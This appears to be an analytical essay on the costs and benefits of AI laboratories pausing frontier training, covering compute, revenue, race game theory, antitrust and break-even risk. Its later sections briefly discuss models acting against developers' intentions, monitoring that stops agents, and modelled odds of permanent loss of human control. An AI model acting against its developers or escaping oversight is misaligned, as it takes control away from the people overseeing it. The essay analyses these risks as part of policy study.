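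A fault may also affect models already on sale. If they were trained in the same flawed environments as the newer model, engineers would first have to check whether they behave the same way. Until then, expanding service could increase the danger that led to the pause.

Restrictions on tool use further limit what a laboratory can sell with the chips freed from training. If it extended a ban like OpenAI's in September to its customers, it would lose coding agents and other products that operate software. It could still sell conversation, translation and summaries, but it would need enough demand for these to use both the chips freed from training and the chips that had run the banned products.

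### Internal inference as research

A laboratory can also give the freed chips to its own staff. This needs no new customers or price cuts, and it avoids some of the security problems of public access. Claude already writes more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase, so more internal inference could be very valuable to the company. Agents could write training software, analyse old experiments and design new ones while the main run is paused.

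They could also prepare material for the next run. A model can write practice problems, solve them and grade the solutions without any change to its parameters. Engineers can save the best results and train on them after the pause. The run would then resume with better data, and perhaps better code, than it had when it stopped, which would make up for part of the lost time.

This lowers the cost of a pause but may also lower its benefit. If the pause was meant to correct a fault in one run, progress elsewhere does little harm. If it was meant to give safety work time to catch up, internal research can use up much of that time. Internal agents may also pose the risk that caused the pause, particularly if they can run code.

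A laboratory that wants to slow capability research therefore has to restrict what its models work on as well as which training jobs run. Anthropic's 14-day rule restricts new models in this way, although older ones can continue. Outsiders would find such a rule difficult to check. According to Gan, Anthropic plans and assesses its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", and its estimate of safety research relied on best-effort labels covering one week.

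Serving customers interferes less with a pause, because most of their work doesn't contribute to the laboratory's next model. But some customers are AI researchers, and the laboratory can learn from how people use its products. It could also spend the revenue on more compute when training resumes.

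## How far a pause sets back progress and revenue

Serving customers with the freed chips brings in money but doesn't advance the paused training run. The next model may therefore arrive late, but the delay from a two-week pause can be shorter than two weeks because other work on the model can continue and the laboratory's compute keeps growing during the pause.

### Work that continues

Pre-training is one of several jobs that have to finish before a launch. Researchers also build RL environments, prepare data, write the software that will serve the model and plan its safety tests. A pause delays the launch more if these other jobs depend on the paused one.

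Suppose pre-training has 60 days left and the RL environments need another 70. The RL stage needs both, so it can't start before day 70 even without a pause. A 14-day pause in pre-training moves its finish to day 74 and delays the RL stage by only four days. If the environments had been due on day 50, the pause would have delayed the RL stage by the full 14 days.

Anthropic also works on several models at once. It describes its launches as continuous and overlapping, according to Dagens PS (2026), a Swedish business site summarising a Reuters report on the company's draft prospectus. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on September 22, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 seven weeks later. A fault in one model need not delay the others unless they share the training environments that caused it.

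### The research clock

Gan offers a way to calculate how much growing compute helps. His "research clock" measures time in research done instead of months. In his model, the speed of progress depends on how much compute goes to capability research and on how good the current model is at helping with it:

*speed of progress = research productivity of the current model × √(research compute)*

Speed grows with the square root of compute, so four times the compute only doubles the speed. Gan assumes that a laboratory's total compute doubles every six months. If research keeps the same share of that compute, compute growth alone doubles the speed every 12 months.

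The next step is to add up the research over time. Call the research done in the first year one unit. In the second year, the laboratory works twice as fast throughout and does two units. After *t* months the total is

*research done = 2^(t/12) − 1*

Gan's scenario covers development from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at nearly every cognitive task. At full speed this takes 18 months and, by the formula, produces 1.83 units of research. The period therefore ends when total research reaches 1.83 units, however long that takes.

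The productivity of the current model does not affect this calculation. In the scenario, research is ten times as fast with the strongest model as with the first, but this only changes how much capability each unit adds. A delayed laboratory passes through the same capability levels with help from the same models, so it still needs 1.83 units.

If the laboratory halves the share of compute it gives to research, its speed falls to 71% of normal, the square root of one half. Doing 1.83 units of work then takes as long as a full-speed laboratory would need for 1.83 ÷ 0.71, or 2.59 units. That is 22.1 months instead of 18, a delay of 4.1 months. Without compute growth, the same cut would stretch the 18 months to 25.5, a delay of 7.5 months, so growth removes almost half of the delay.

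These delays come from one author's calibrated scenario, and nobody has measured them in a real laboratory. Gan took the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed the tenfold gain in research speed. He calls the six-month doubling illustrative. Anthropic's compute spending doubled about every six months from mid-2025 to mid-2026, but Gan considers that a fast case, and spending can also rise because prices rise.

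### A full stop of half a month

The figures here come from applying Gan's formula to a two-week pause, a case his paper does not work out. Suppose a laboratory stops all capability research for half a month while its suppliers keep delivering new chips. A pause at the start of the 18 months loses 0.029 units of research. By the end, the laboratory works 2.83 times as fast as at the start, so it can make up the loss in 0.18 months, or about five days.

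A later pause loses more research, because the laboratory has more compute to leave unused, and it also leaves less time to catch up.

| When the half-month stop begins | Research lost | Delay to the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.029 units | 0.18 months (5 days) |
| After 9 months | 0.049 units | 0.30 months (9 days) |
| Just before the end | 0.083 units | 0.50 months (15 days) |

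A simple rule confirms these results. The delay is roughly the length of the pause divided by the factor by which research speed grows between the pause and the end of the period. Speed grows by a factor of 2.83 over the whole period and 1.68 over its second half, so a half-month pause causes a delay of about 0.18 months at the start and 0.30 months at the midpoint. Just before the end, no growth remains, so the delay is about the full half month.

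A pause delays the next model by more than the table suggests. After a pause at the start, a level of capability due one month later arrives 14 days late, and one due a year later arrives about eight days late. Compute growth reduces the delay to long-term progress much more than the delay to the next launch. A company that sells each model as it comes out will face the 14-day delay first.

These estimates assume that compute keeps growing during the pause. That is reasonable for a short pause at one laboratory, because its contracts keep bringing new capacity whether or not it is training. If growth stopped too, the delay would be half a month whenever the pause happened. Gan makes this harsher assumption in his example of a 12-month pause. If compute kept growing but doubled only once a year, a pause at the start would delay the end by 0.30 months instead of 0.18.

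The clock is also based on the assumption that more chips always speed up research. Some experiments have to run one after another, and people need time to understand the results, so a real laboratory might catch up more slowly. But none of the pauses in 2026 is known to have stopped all capability research. If a laboratory moved only half of its research compute elsewhere, it would lose 29% of its progress during the pause instead of half, because progress in this model grows with the square root of compute.

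A laboratory can also choose not to catch up. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, shows that a laboratory that starts late can follow its original path with a smaller share of its compute, because its total compute has grown. After waiting a year, it needs only an eighth of its compute for research instead of half. After a half-month wait, the same formula gives 47% instead of 50%. Every milestone is half a month late, but the laboratory can give the 3% of compute this frees to customers or to safety research. Catching up removes some of the delay but also gives safety researchers less time before each new capability arrives, which affects how much danger the pause removes.

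### How much revenue depends on new models

Anthropic told investors that releasing more capable models is essential to attracting customers and increasing revenue, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay for what they use. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) quotes the company as expecting this usage-based revenue to remain "the substantial majority of total revenue for the foreseeable future". A model that can do more work can therefore bring in more money from these customers without a new contract.

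Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of the previous quarter's revenue. Many customers simply move to the newest version of a model they already use, and most of them would presumably have kept paying for the old one if the new one had been late. A late launch therefore costs only the difference between what customers spend on the new model and what they would have spent on its predecessor.

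The evidence on that difference is mixed. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled, from $4.7 billion in the March quarter to $11.6 billion in the June quarter, even though it withheld Mythos, its most capable model, from most customers for most of that time. Growth slowed in the September quarter, after the company released a safer version. But export controls interrupted sales of that version for several weeks, so the slowdown is weak evidence of how much revenue the launch added.

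The two explanations for the slowdown imply very different costs of delay. If thezvi is right that Claude models had become weaker relative to competitors, releasing a model late is expensive. If demand is close to saturation, as Understanding AI suggests it might be, launching a better model two weeks earlier would add little revenue. Thezvi also mentions customers' concerns about how Fable retains data, and claims that AI use dips in the summer.

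October, the first full month after Opus 5.5 came out, is a weak test of whether a new model speeds up revenue growth. Anthropic's annual revenue rate rose that month from about $71 billion to $81 billion, or 14%. Revenue had grown by 47% between the June and September quarters, which is also nearly 14% a month. Growth therefore did not clearly accelerate, but a 20% cut in Opus prices in September may have hidden some growth in use, and one month is a short time for large companies to adopt a new model.

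Revenue also depends on work that a training pause doesn't have to stop. In The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026), Anthropic attributes its growth partly to wider business adoption and to products such as Claude Code and Claude Cowork. Engineers can improve these products while a training run is paused. During its summer safety work, however, Anthropic moved product engineers to security and paused new features. These changes may have delayed revenue sooner than the missed RL training did.

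### The $0.9 billion estimate

Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.56 billion in the June quarter to $16.96 billion in the September quarter. Suppose all of this growth had come two weeks later. If revenue grows by a steady percentage each week, and a quarter has 13 weeks, the loss in the September quarter is

*$16.96 billion × [1 − (11.56 ÷ 16.96)^(2/13)] = $0.97 billion*

That is 5.7% of the quarter's revenue. If revenue instead grows by the same dollar amount each week, the loss is $0.83 billion, or 4.9%. A reasonable round figure is $0.9 billion.

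For comparison, The Indian Express reports that Anthropic estimates 5 to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found were violating its policies or commercial terms. Blocking them all from the start would have cost Anthropic a similar share of its revenue.

The $0.9 billion estimate is an upper bound for that quarter because it assumes that all growth depends on new training and that every launch slips by the full two weeks. Some growth came from new customers, extra serving capacity, and existing customers who found more uses for models they already had. If half the growth depended on new models and launches slipped by 60% of the pause (the middle row of the table), the loss would be about $270 million.

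These figures also measure revenue, not profit. After serving costs, partner fees and marketing, Anthropic keeps about 66 cents of each dollar of sales. On that basis, the upper bound falls to $0.6 billion and the $270 million figure to about $180 million.

The upper limits for the cost of delay and the cost of idle hardware are similar. Two weeks of idle compute would have cost at most $570 million at the June quarter's rate of spending and about $1 billion at the September quarter's. But the laboratory can start reducing the hardware cost within days by giving the chips other work, while it can reduce the cost of delay only by catching up.

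Losses over several years could exceed the $0.9 billion. If the laboratory never catches up, its revenue will still be two weeks behind in each later quarter. At October's rate of growth, that delay would cost about $1.1 billion per quarter.

The total cost depends on how far revenue eventually rises. Dagens PS reports that hopes for Anthropic's valuation rest on a forecast of $190 billion to $200 billion in revenue for 2028. If annual revenue rose from the September quarter's rate of $68 billion to $200 billion and then levelled off, a two-week delay that was never made up would cost two weeks' worth of the difference, or about $5 billion. That loss would build up over more than two years, and a laboratory that caught up would lose less.

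### What makes a delay more expensive

Fixed dates can turn a short delay into a long one. A bank that chooses its AI supplier every January may not postpone its decision by two weeks for a new model, and the laboratory might then have to wait a year for another chance. This problem is limited for Anthropic because most of its revenue depends on use, so many of its customers can switch to a new model on the day it appears. But a launch that slips past the end of a measurement period could also make Anthropic miss one of the revenue targets that Google may attach to its funding.

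Large customers add to the risk. Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about 21% of revenue in the September quarter, an average of $0.7 billion each. Losing one of them to a rival for a quarter would cost nearly as much as delaying all growth by two weeks. According to Dagens PS, many of the largest customers have no long-term contracts.

Because AI prices are falling, a model that launches two weeks late also misses the weeks when each unit of its output would have sold for the most. Yeni Şafak cites data from the research firm Morningstar that AI text-processing prices fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in October 2026. If the decline was steady, prices fell about 15% a month, or 7% every two weeks. Total revenue can still rise if use grows faster than prices fall, as it has so far.

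The chips also normally lose value while a run is paused, but the carrying cost already includes that loss, so adding it to the cost of delay would count it twice.

Idle staff are a small expense. Anthropic moved roughly 150 people to security work. If each costs $1 million a year, which is only a guess, two weeks of their time would cost about $6 million. They were fixing the problems that made the company cautious, so they were not idle either.

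Losing experienced researchers would be more serious, because a laboratory can't replace them in a few weeks. Anthropic had only about 5,300 employees at the end of September, and Financial Express puts its revenue over the previous 12 months at more than $6.6 million per employee. Some researchers might leave if a long pause kept them from their work. But reports on the 2026 pauses don't mention anyone leaving because of them, and one prominent departure was for the opposite reason. When Jacob Coxon left his research job at Anthropic on September 8, he wrote that AI companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. A pause may give staff who share his concerns a reason to stay.

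## What rivals gain when one laboratory pauses

Delaying a model costs a company more when a competitor is ready to take the customers who would have bought it. Frontier AI companies usually have such a competitor, because no company has stayed ahead for long.

### How long a lead lasts

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 held the top score for about a year, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, the top-scoring model changed 17 times, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Apart from GPT-4, OpenAI's o1 stayed longest, at just over three months.

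A laboratory's lead lasts longer than a model's, because laboratories sometimes beat their own record. Globaia, which uses the same index, counts 12 times when the lead passed from one laboratory to another. If the first was in February 2024 and the count runs to autumn 2026, a laboratory held the lead for a little under three months on average.

Two weeks is a noticeable part of either period. A laboratory that releases a record-setting model two weeks late will normally lose two weeks in the lead, because the delay doesn't change when its rival's next model arrives. If changes of lead come at random, there is also roughly a one-in-six chance that a rival sets a new record during those two weeks, in which case the late model might never lead.

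Chinese laboratories are further behind. Since 2023 their models have trailed American ones by seven months on average and never by less than four, according to Epoch AI. A two-week pause by one American company would narrow even a four-month gap by less than an eighth, and would not narrow it at all if another American company were in the lead.

Customers care about price as well as quality. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, tracks which developers offer the best quality at a given price. The number of these developers rose from two to eight in three years, and a developer tends to stay in the group for only a few months.

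When customers can switch freely, a laboratory whose model is late loses business sooner but can also win it back more easily. A software company that pays by use can send its requests to a rival on the day a better model appears, and send them back when the delayed one arrives. The customers who stay away are mostly those who have rebuilt their products around the rival's tools or signed a long contract, and few companies do either within two weeks.

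### The race argument

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model to formalize the argument that competition erodes safety. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

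Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If the winner succeeds, each losing team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much the teams mind losing to one another. At *e* = 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety slightly raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth its safety level times *e*. But with *n* teams it would have won anyway one time in *n*, and in those cases it has only added risk. The gain and the loss balance at

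*safety = μ ÷ (e × n)*

or at 1, if the formula gives more than 1. With μ and *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and cause a disaster half the time. Five teams choose 0.2 and cause one 80% of the time. If *e* is only 0.5, two teams choose complete safety.

If the teams can see how capable the others are, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*, which is just low enough to keep the second team from competing. It therefore takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks, and almost none when the teams are nearly level. For two teams with μ and *e* both equal to 1, knowing each other's capabilities raises the probability of disaster from 50% to 67%.

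This gives a careful laboratory a good reason to protect its lead. But in the model, the winner takes everything and each team chooses its safety level only once, so no team can pause, watch what the others do and resume. The model helps explain why competing laboratories might neglect safety in general, but it can't be used to estimate what a laboratory would lose by pausing for two weeks.

### Two laboratories and one pause

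In a hypothetical example, laboratories A and B find similar faults in their training runs.

- A pause costs a laboratory $100 million in idle chips and delay.
- If only one laboratory pauses, the other takes $600 million of business from it.
- Each run that continues costs both laboratories $400 million in expected losses, because an accident at either one would bring lawsuits, new rules and lost trust to both.

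| Result in $ million | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A: −100, B: −100 | A: −1,100, B: +200 |
| A continues | A: +200, B: −1,100 | A: −800, B: −800 |

If laboratory B pauses, laboratory A gains $200 million by continuing or loses $100 million by pausing. If B continues, A loses $800 million by continuing or $1.1 billion by pausing. A therefore does better by continuing in either case, and so does B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both continue and lose $800 million each, although they would have lost only $100 million each by pausing together.

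Under these assumptions, a laboratory continues whenever

*its own expected loss from an accident < cost of the pause + business lost to the rival*

which here is 400 < 700. The result depends heavily on the last term. If the pause is so short that a rival can take only $200 million of business, the right-hand side falls to 300, and each laboratory does better to pause whatever the other does. The table also leaves out harm to the public, which neither company would pay for in full.

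The dilemma gets worse if one continuing run would do as much damage as two. Pausing alone then prevents none of the damage, so a laboratory that expects its rival to continue will never pause, however bad the accident could be. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a contest in which everyone shares the catastrophe and the winner gains a sizeable advantage, and similarly finds that competitors race as if the danger did not exist.

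*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that the situation is a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that the gains from winning may be smaller than they look, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. In the table, A treats B's choice as fixed. If B decides partly by watching A, the table omits a further drawback of continuing, which is that it makes B more likely to continue too.

### What the models of 2026 add

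In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. As more firms compete, each spends a larger share of its resources on speed. Once the number of firms passes a certain threshold, they race even though they expect to end up worse off, because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part.

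In this model, if one firm credibly commits to moving more slowly, its rivals should also slow down, according to a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the three economists work. A two-week pause may not be a credible enough commitment to have this effect, since the company can end it whenever it likes.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a weaker response from rivals. Three laboratories start by giving half their compute to capability research, and Gan assumes a 75% probability of catastrophe at that speed. If one laboratory cuts its capability research to almost nothing, the other two reduce theirs only to 35% of their compute, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57%. If all three followed the same rule, it would fall to 6%.

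If one laboratory slows down slightly, its rivals may not react, or may even speed up. In Gan's model with three laboratories, rivals slow down too only if the prize for winning is more than three times what each laboratory keeps whether or not it wins. If the prize is smaller than that, they speed up. In his main case the prize is exactly three times that amount, so rivals don't react. The laboratories in the model also choose one research share for the whole period of rapid progress, so the results describe lasting restraint rather than a two-week pause.

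Whether laboratories stop also depends on what they can see of each other. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can stop but cannot resume. When the danger is high enough, each wants to stop if the other does. If they see each other's decisions immediately, the race ends at a definite point. If the news travels slowly, or if each suspects that the other will never stop, they may continue until disaster strikes. Faster detection can also backfire, because a firm that can quickly confirm a rival's stop has a reason to wait for the rival to go first.

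*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets firms pause and resume, which is closer to what happened in 2026. It assumes that safety research advances at a steady rate and that danger begins when the most capable AI model gets ahead of that research. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, the leader pauses at some distance ahead of safety research and waits for either the research or its rival to catch up. At intermediate levels of danger, both patterns are stable, and which one occurs depends on what the firms expect.

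From their formulas, both firms are better off keeping pace with safety than racing forever when

*yearly danger ≥ (1 − relative speed of safety research) × yearly profit growth from racing*

If racing together raises each firm's profits by 20% a year and safety research moves half as fast as full-speed development, the threshold is a 10% danger per year. A single firm may still be tempted to race when the danger is higher, because it gains more by racing alone than by racing alongside its rival.

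Firms are more tempted to press ahead when they can hide their progress until they release a model, because they can build a larger lead before rivals respond. Prompt disclosure of pauses and restarts should therefore reduce that temptation. OpenAI did not disclose its October restart for three weeks, the sort of delay that makes rivals less willing to wait.

Both models have only two firms and a disaster that permanently ends all profits, so they are less informative about a limited accident in a market with several strong competitors.

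### The value of a two-week lead

Gan's model roughly estimates that each month of head start raises a laboratory's odds of winning the commercial prize against a given rival by about 7.8%, and that a full year multiplies them by 2.5. If a pause puts one of three equal laboratories half a month behind, its chance of winning drops from 33.3% to 32.5%.

If commercial leadership is worth $1 trillion, a loss of 0.8 percentage points is worth about $8 billion, several times the upper limit for the cost of idle hardware. A laboratory that uses its growing compute to reduce the delay to 0.18 months, as in the earlier example, loses 0.3 points, or about $3 billion.

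The 7.8% is the weak point because Gan chose it instead of measuring it. He picked a value that would make three competing laboratories want to spend half their compute on research, as his scenario assumes. The true value of a month is smaller if customers switch back as easily as they leave, and larger if early success locks them in. The formula counts only differences in timing, so laboratories that pause for the same length of time lose nothing to each other.

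### What the laboratories have said and done

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Dario Amodei agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Both remarks appear in Fudenberg and Koh's July paper.

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safeguards, whether or not other developers paused too. In February 2026 the company dropped this commitment and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace.

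The new condition resembles the result in Armstrong's model, where caution depends on the size of the lead. It also means the policy no longer requires a pause when the race is close, which is when laboratories are most likely to need one. Anthropic nevertheless delayed its next base model later in the year, and OpenAI twice stopped training on its own, so competition has not made unilateral pauses impossible.

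On September 12, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay calling on the industry to slow down until safety research can catch up. *AI Pacing Agreements*, from the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that he proposed slower development rather than a halt. The first of his three steps is to give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access to each company. The second is coordinated safety standards among companies in democratic countries, and the third is global agreements, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported the call the same day.

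As thezvi reads it, Anthropic's S-1 makes any general slowdown conditional on the whole industry joining. This is consistent with the essay, which asked for joint action, but it is a much weaker commitment than the 2023 one.

In an open letter, employees of frontier AI companies wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to deliberately slow frontier AI development as a whole. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counts 1,224 signatories from these companies and points out that they did not ask for a slower pace now.

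Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. He thinks each company can deal with its own problems. Meta did sign the voluntary White House accord of September 29, along with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The accord covers safety controls and audits, but Gan notes that it does not address how fast companies develop their models.

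Critics have questioned the motives behind calls to slow AI development. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that costly rules would protect Anthropic and other established companies from newcomers. These are reasons to be careful about who writes the rules, but they apply less to a pause that a company imposes only on itself, because it takes the loss while its competitors remain free to continue.

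### Why laboratories can't simply agree

American competition law makes a joint pause risky. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint slowdown can look like an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation. The law firm Holland & Knight says existing exemptions, including one for joint research and production, offer only partial protection.

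By September 20, four consumers had already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow AI (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). Their complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordination on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one.

Legal experts disagree about whether an exemption is justified. Before these events, Felstead warned in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) that fear of antitrust scrutiny could deter even clearly beneficial cooperation, such as joint safety tests. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), Hanley and Rao call the request for an exemption a ruse. Gan suggests treating safety standards and limits on research speed differently from agreements on prices or output,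 but does not claim that an exemption would be harmless.

A laboratory that decides on its own to pause makes no agreement, so this part of the law does not prohibit the pause. A rival is also free to pause independently. Companies are therefore legally freest to take the kind of pause that achieves least in Gan's model. A laboratory that says it will pause only if others do takes more legal risk, because a plaintiff can present the statement as an invitation to collude.

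### Whether a careful laboratory hands over the lead

The case against pausing alone goes beyond lost sales. If the most careful laboratory stops, less careful ones build the most capable models, attract the best researchers and have more influence on regulation. The careful one earns less money to spend on safety research and may come under pressure to cut corners when it resumes. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of participants repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development, and found that those who fell behind tended to choose unsafe development. An experimental game is only weak evidence about a large company, but the worry about cutting corners is reasonable.

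These arguments are strong against a year-long pause by one laboratory but much weaker against a two-week pause, which is too short for a rival to hire away a research team or gain lasting influence over regulators. Waiting can even have advantages. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that firms may delay a product launch to learn from rivals' experiments, including their mistakes.

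The two leading laboratories have both paused, which limits how much either gained on the other. Outsiders can't calculate the net effect, because the two stopped different kinds of work for different lengths of time. But counting all of either company's paused time as lost lead would overstate the loss, although Google, Meta and SpaceXAI could still have gained on both.

There is no sign so far that OpenAI lost its position because of its summer pause. GPT-6 Astra, the model it had delayed, came out in September and got the top score on Epoch AI's index. A mid-August report had put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue above $40 billion, and at the end of September Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that it was close to $70 billion. Growth that fast would be extraordinary, so the two figures may not be comparable, but they don't suggest that customers left.

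Anthropic's accounts don't show many customers switching from OpenAI either. Its growth slowed in the September quarter, which covered OpenAI's summer pause and the start of its September pause. But Anthropic was short of compute and lost several weeks of Fable 5 sales to export controls, so it may have been unable to serve everyone who wanted to switch. The effects of the September pause and of shelving GPT-6.1 Astra could also take longer to appear.

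A laboratory could lose far more of its lead from a serious accident than from a pause. Homeland Security News Wire compares AI companies with Boeing, which hid limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. After two crashes that killed 346 people, American regulators grounded the aircraft for about 20 months.

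## How much risk a pause must remove to be worth its cost

A laboratory that is deciding whether to pause doesn't know whether an accident would otherwise happen. It has to weigh the cost of stopping against a smaller chance of a much larger loss. A pause is worth its cost if

*fall in the probability of harm × size of the harm > net cost of the pause*

Dividing the net cost by the size of the harm gives the break-even point, the smallest fall in probability that justifies the pause.

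### The break-even point for a company and for society

Suppose a two-week pause costs $570 million, the upper limit for Anthropic's idle hardware at its June-quarter rate of spending, and the accident it might prevent would make the company worthless. Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion at the price of its November share sale. To break even, the pause must reduce the probability of the accident by 570 million ÷ 1.5 trillion, or about 0.04 percentage points (one chance in 2,600).

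The full cost could be much higher, because the $570 million leaves out the costs of delay and of losing ground to rivals. To justify ten times that cost, $5.7 billion, the pause would have to lower the probability by 0.38 percentage points.

For society, the harm includes deaths. American agencies routinely value a life at about $10 million or more when they write safety rules, according to *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), which cites the environmental and transport authorities. At $10 million per life, a disaster that killed a million people would cost $10 trillion.

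| What the accident would destroy | Size of the harm | Fall needed if the pause costs $570 million | Fall needed if it costs $5.7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company worth $1.5 trillion | $1.5 trillion | 0.038 points | 0.38 points |
| 10,000 lives | $100 billion | 0.57 points | 5.7 points |
| 1 million lives | $10 trillion | 0.0057 points | 0.057 points |

A $570 million pause that reduced the risk by 0.02 percentage points would be worth its cost to a society facing a million deaths, but not to Anthropic's shareholders. The answers differ mainly because a company can't lose more than it is worth. If Anthropic caused $10 trillion of harm, its shareholders would bear at most 15% of it. If an accident would kill fewer than 150,000 people, a company that expected it to be ruinous would have a stronger financial reason to pause than the deaths alone would give society.

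Society's costs also differ from the company's. When a customer leaves Anthropic for OpenAI during a pause, Anthropic loses the sale, but the customer still gets a model and OpenAI gains the revenue. Society does lose from idle chips and from the later arrival of useful AI. But a pause at one laboratory may do little for society if a rival continues the same dangerous work.

### Why a low threshold proves little

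A pause meets even a threshold of 0.04 percentage points only if the work done during it changes what happens afterwards. Suppose engineers believe that a fault has a 1% chance of destroying the company, and that two weeks without training gives them an extra 10% chance of finding and repairing it. The pause then removes 0.1 points of risk, which is enough if it costs $570 million but too little if it costs $5.7 billion. If the extra chance of a repair is only 2%, the pause removes 0.02 points, which is too little at either cost.

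Repairs that the engineers would have made with training still running don't count towards the total. No one can measure a change of 0.04 points in the probability of an event that has never happened. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* notes that the outside assessments of risk at AI companies published by the evaluation group METR contain no quantitative estimates. The numbers in the calculation are judgments, and a laboratory can easily choose ones that support its preference for or against a pause.

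A pause can lower risk in four main ways. Engineers can repair a known fault, as OpenAI's engineers did in September when they fixed flaws its agents had found in its research environments. They can build better safeguards, such as monitoring that stops an agent before it does damage. Researchers can learn something about safety that also protects later models. They can also test the model to learn how dangerous it is.

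Testing reduces risk only if the results can change the decision, so a developer who has already fixed the restart date gains nothing from them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom models a developer who has a finished, very capable system but doesn't know whether its risk of causing a catastrophe is 1%, 99% or one of five values in between (*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, 2026). Each time safety work cuts the risk by a fifth, the developer runs another test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. These tests can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one, but they do expose the most dangerous systems. The best policy is to release early if the system keeps passing and to keep working if it keeps failing.

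A pause that produces no repairs, safeguards, knowledge or useful test results may have no benefit. It can even add danger, depending on where the danger comes from.

### State risk and step risk

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan uses a distinction that Bostrom introduced in 2014. State risk is the danger of having a model of a given capability in the world. It builds up every month because the model keeps getting new chances to act against its developers' intentions. Step risk is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. It builds up with each unit of capability gained, however long that takes.

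*monthly risk = (state risk + step risk × speed of progress) × share of risk that safety knowledge leaves*

A pause sets the speed of progress to zero, which stops step risk while state risk continues. When training resumes, the laboratory still faces all the same steps, so the pause has only postponed the step risk. Safety knowledge is the only term in the formula that reduces both kinds of risk.

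Gan quantifies this for the 18-month period that his research clock covers. He defines the catastrophe as a permanent loss of human control over AI. He takes its 75% probability at full speed from an example by the AI Futures Project, which says it is highly uncertain about the figure. He notes that other forecasters have put the probability of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and that median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10%.

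If a laboratory stops for a year at the start of this period, learns nothing about safety and resumes with the same compute, it follows the same path a year late. The only change is an extra year of state risk from the first model. That model isn't very dangerous, so the probability of catastrophe rises only from 75% to 75.7%.

The result reverses if compute keeps growing during the pause. The laboratory catches up after it resumes training, so it spends less time with each of the more dangerous models and accumulates less state risk. In Gan's scenario, even if nobody learns anything during the pause, the risk avoided is about seven times the risk added by the year of waiting, and the probability of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points.

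The later a pause begins, the more dangerous the model the laboratory has during it, so each month of waiting is riskier, while the reduction in risk afterwards hardly changes. For a 12-month pause, the risk during the pause equals the reduction afterwards if the pause begins at month 12.8. An unproductive 12-month pause that begins later than that raises the overall risk.

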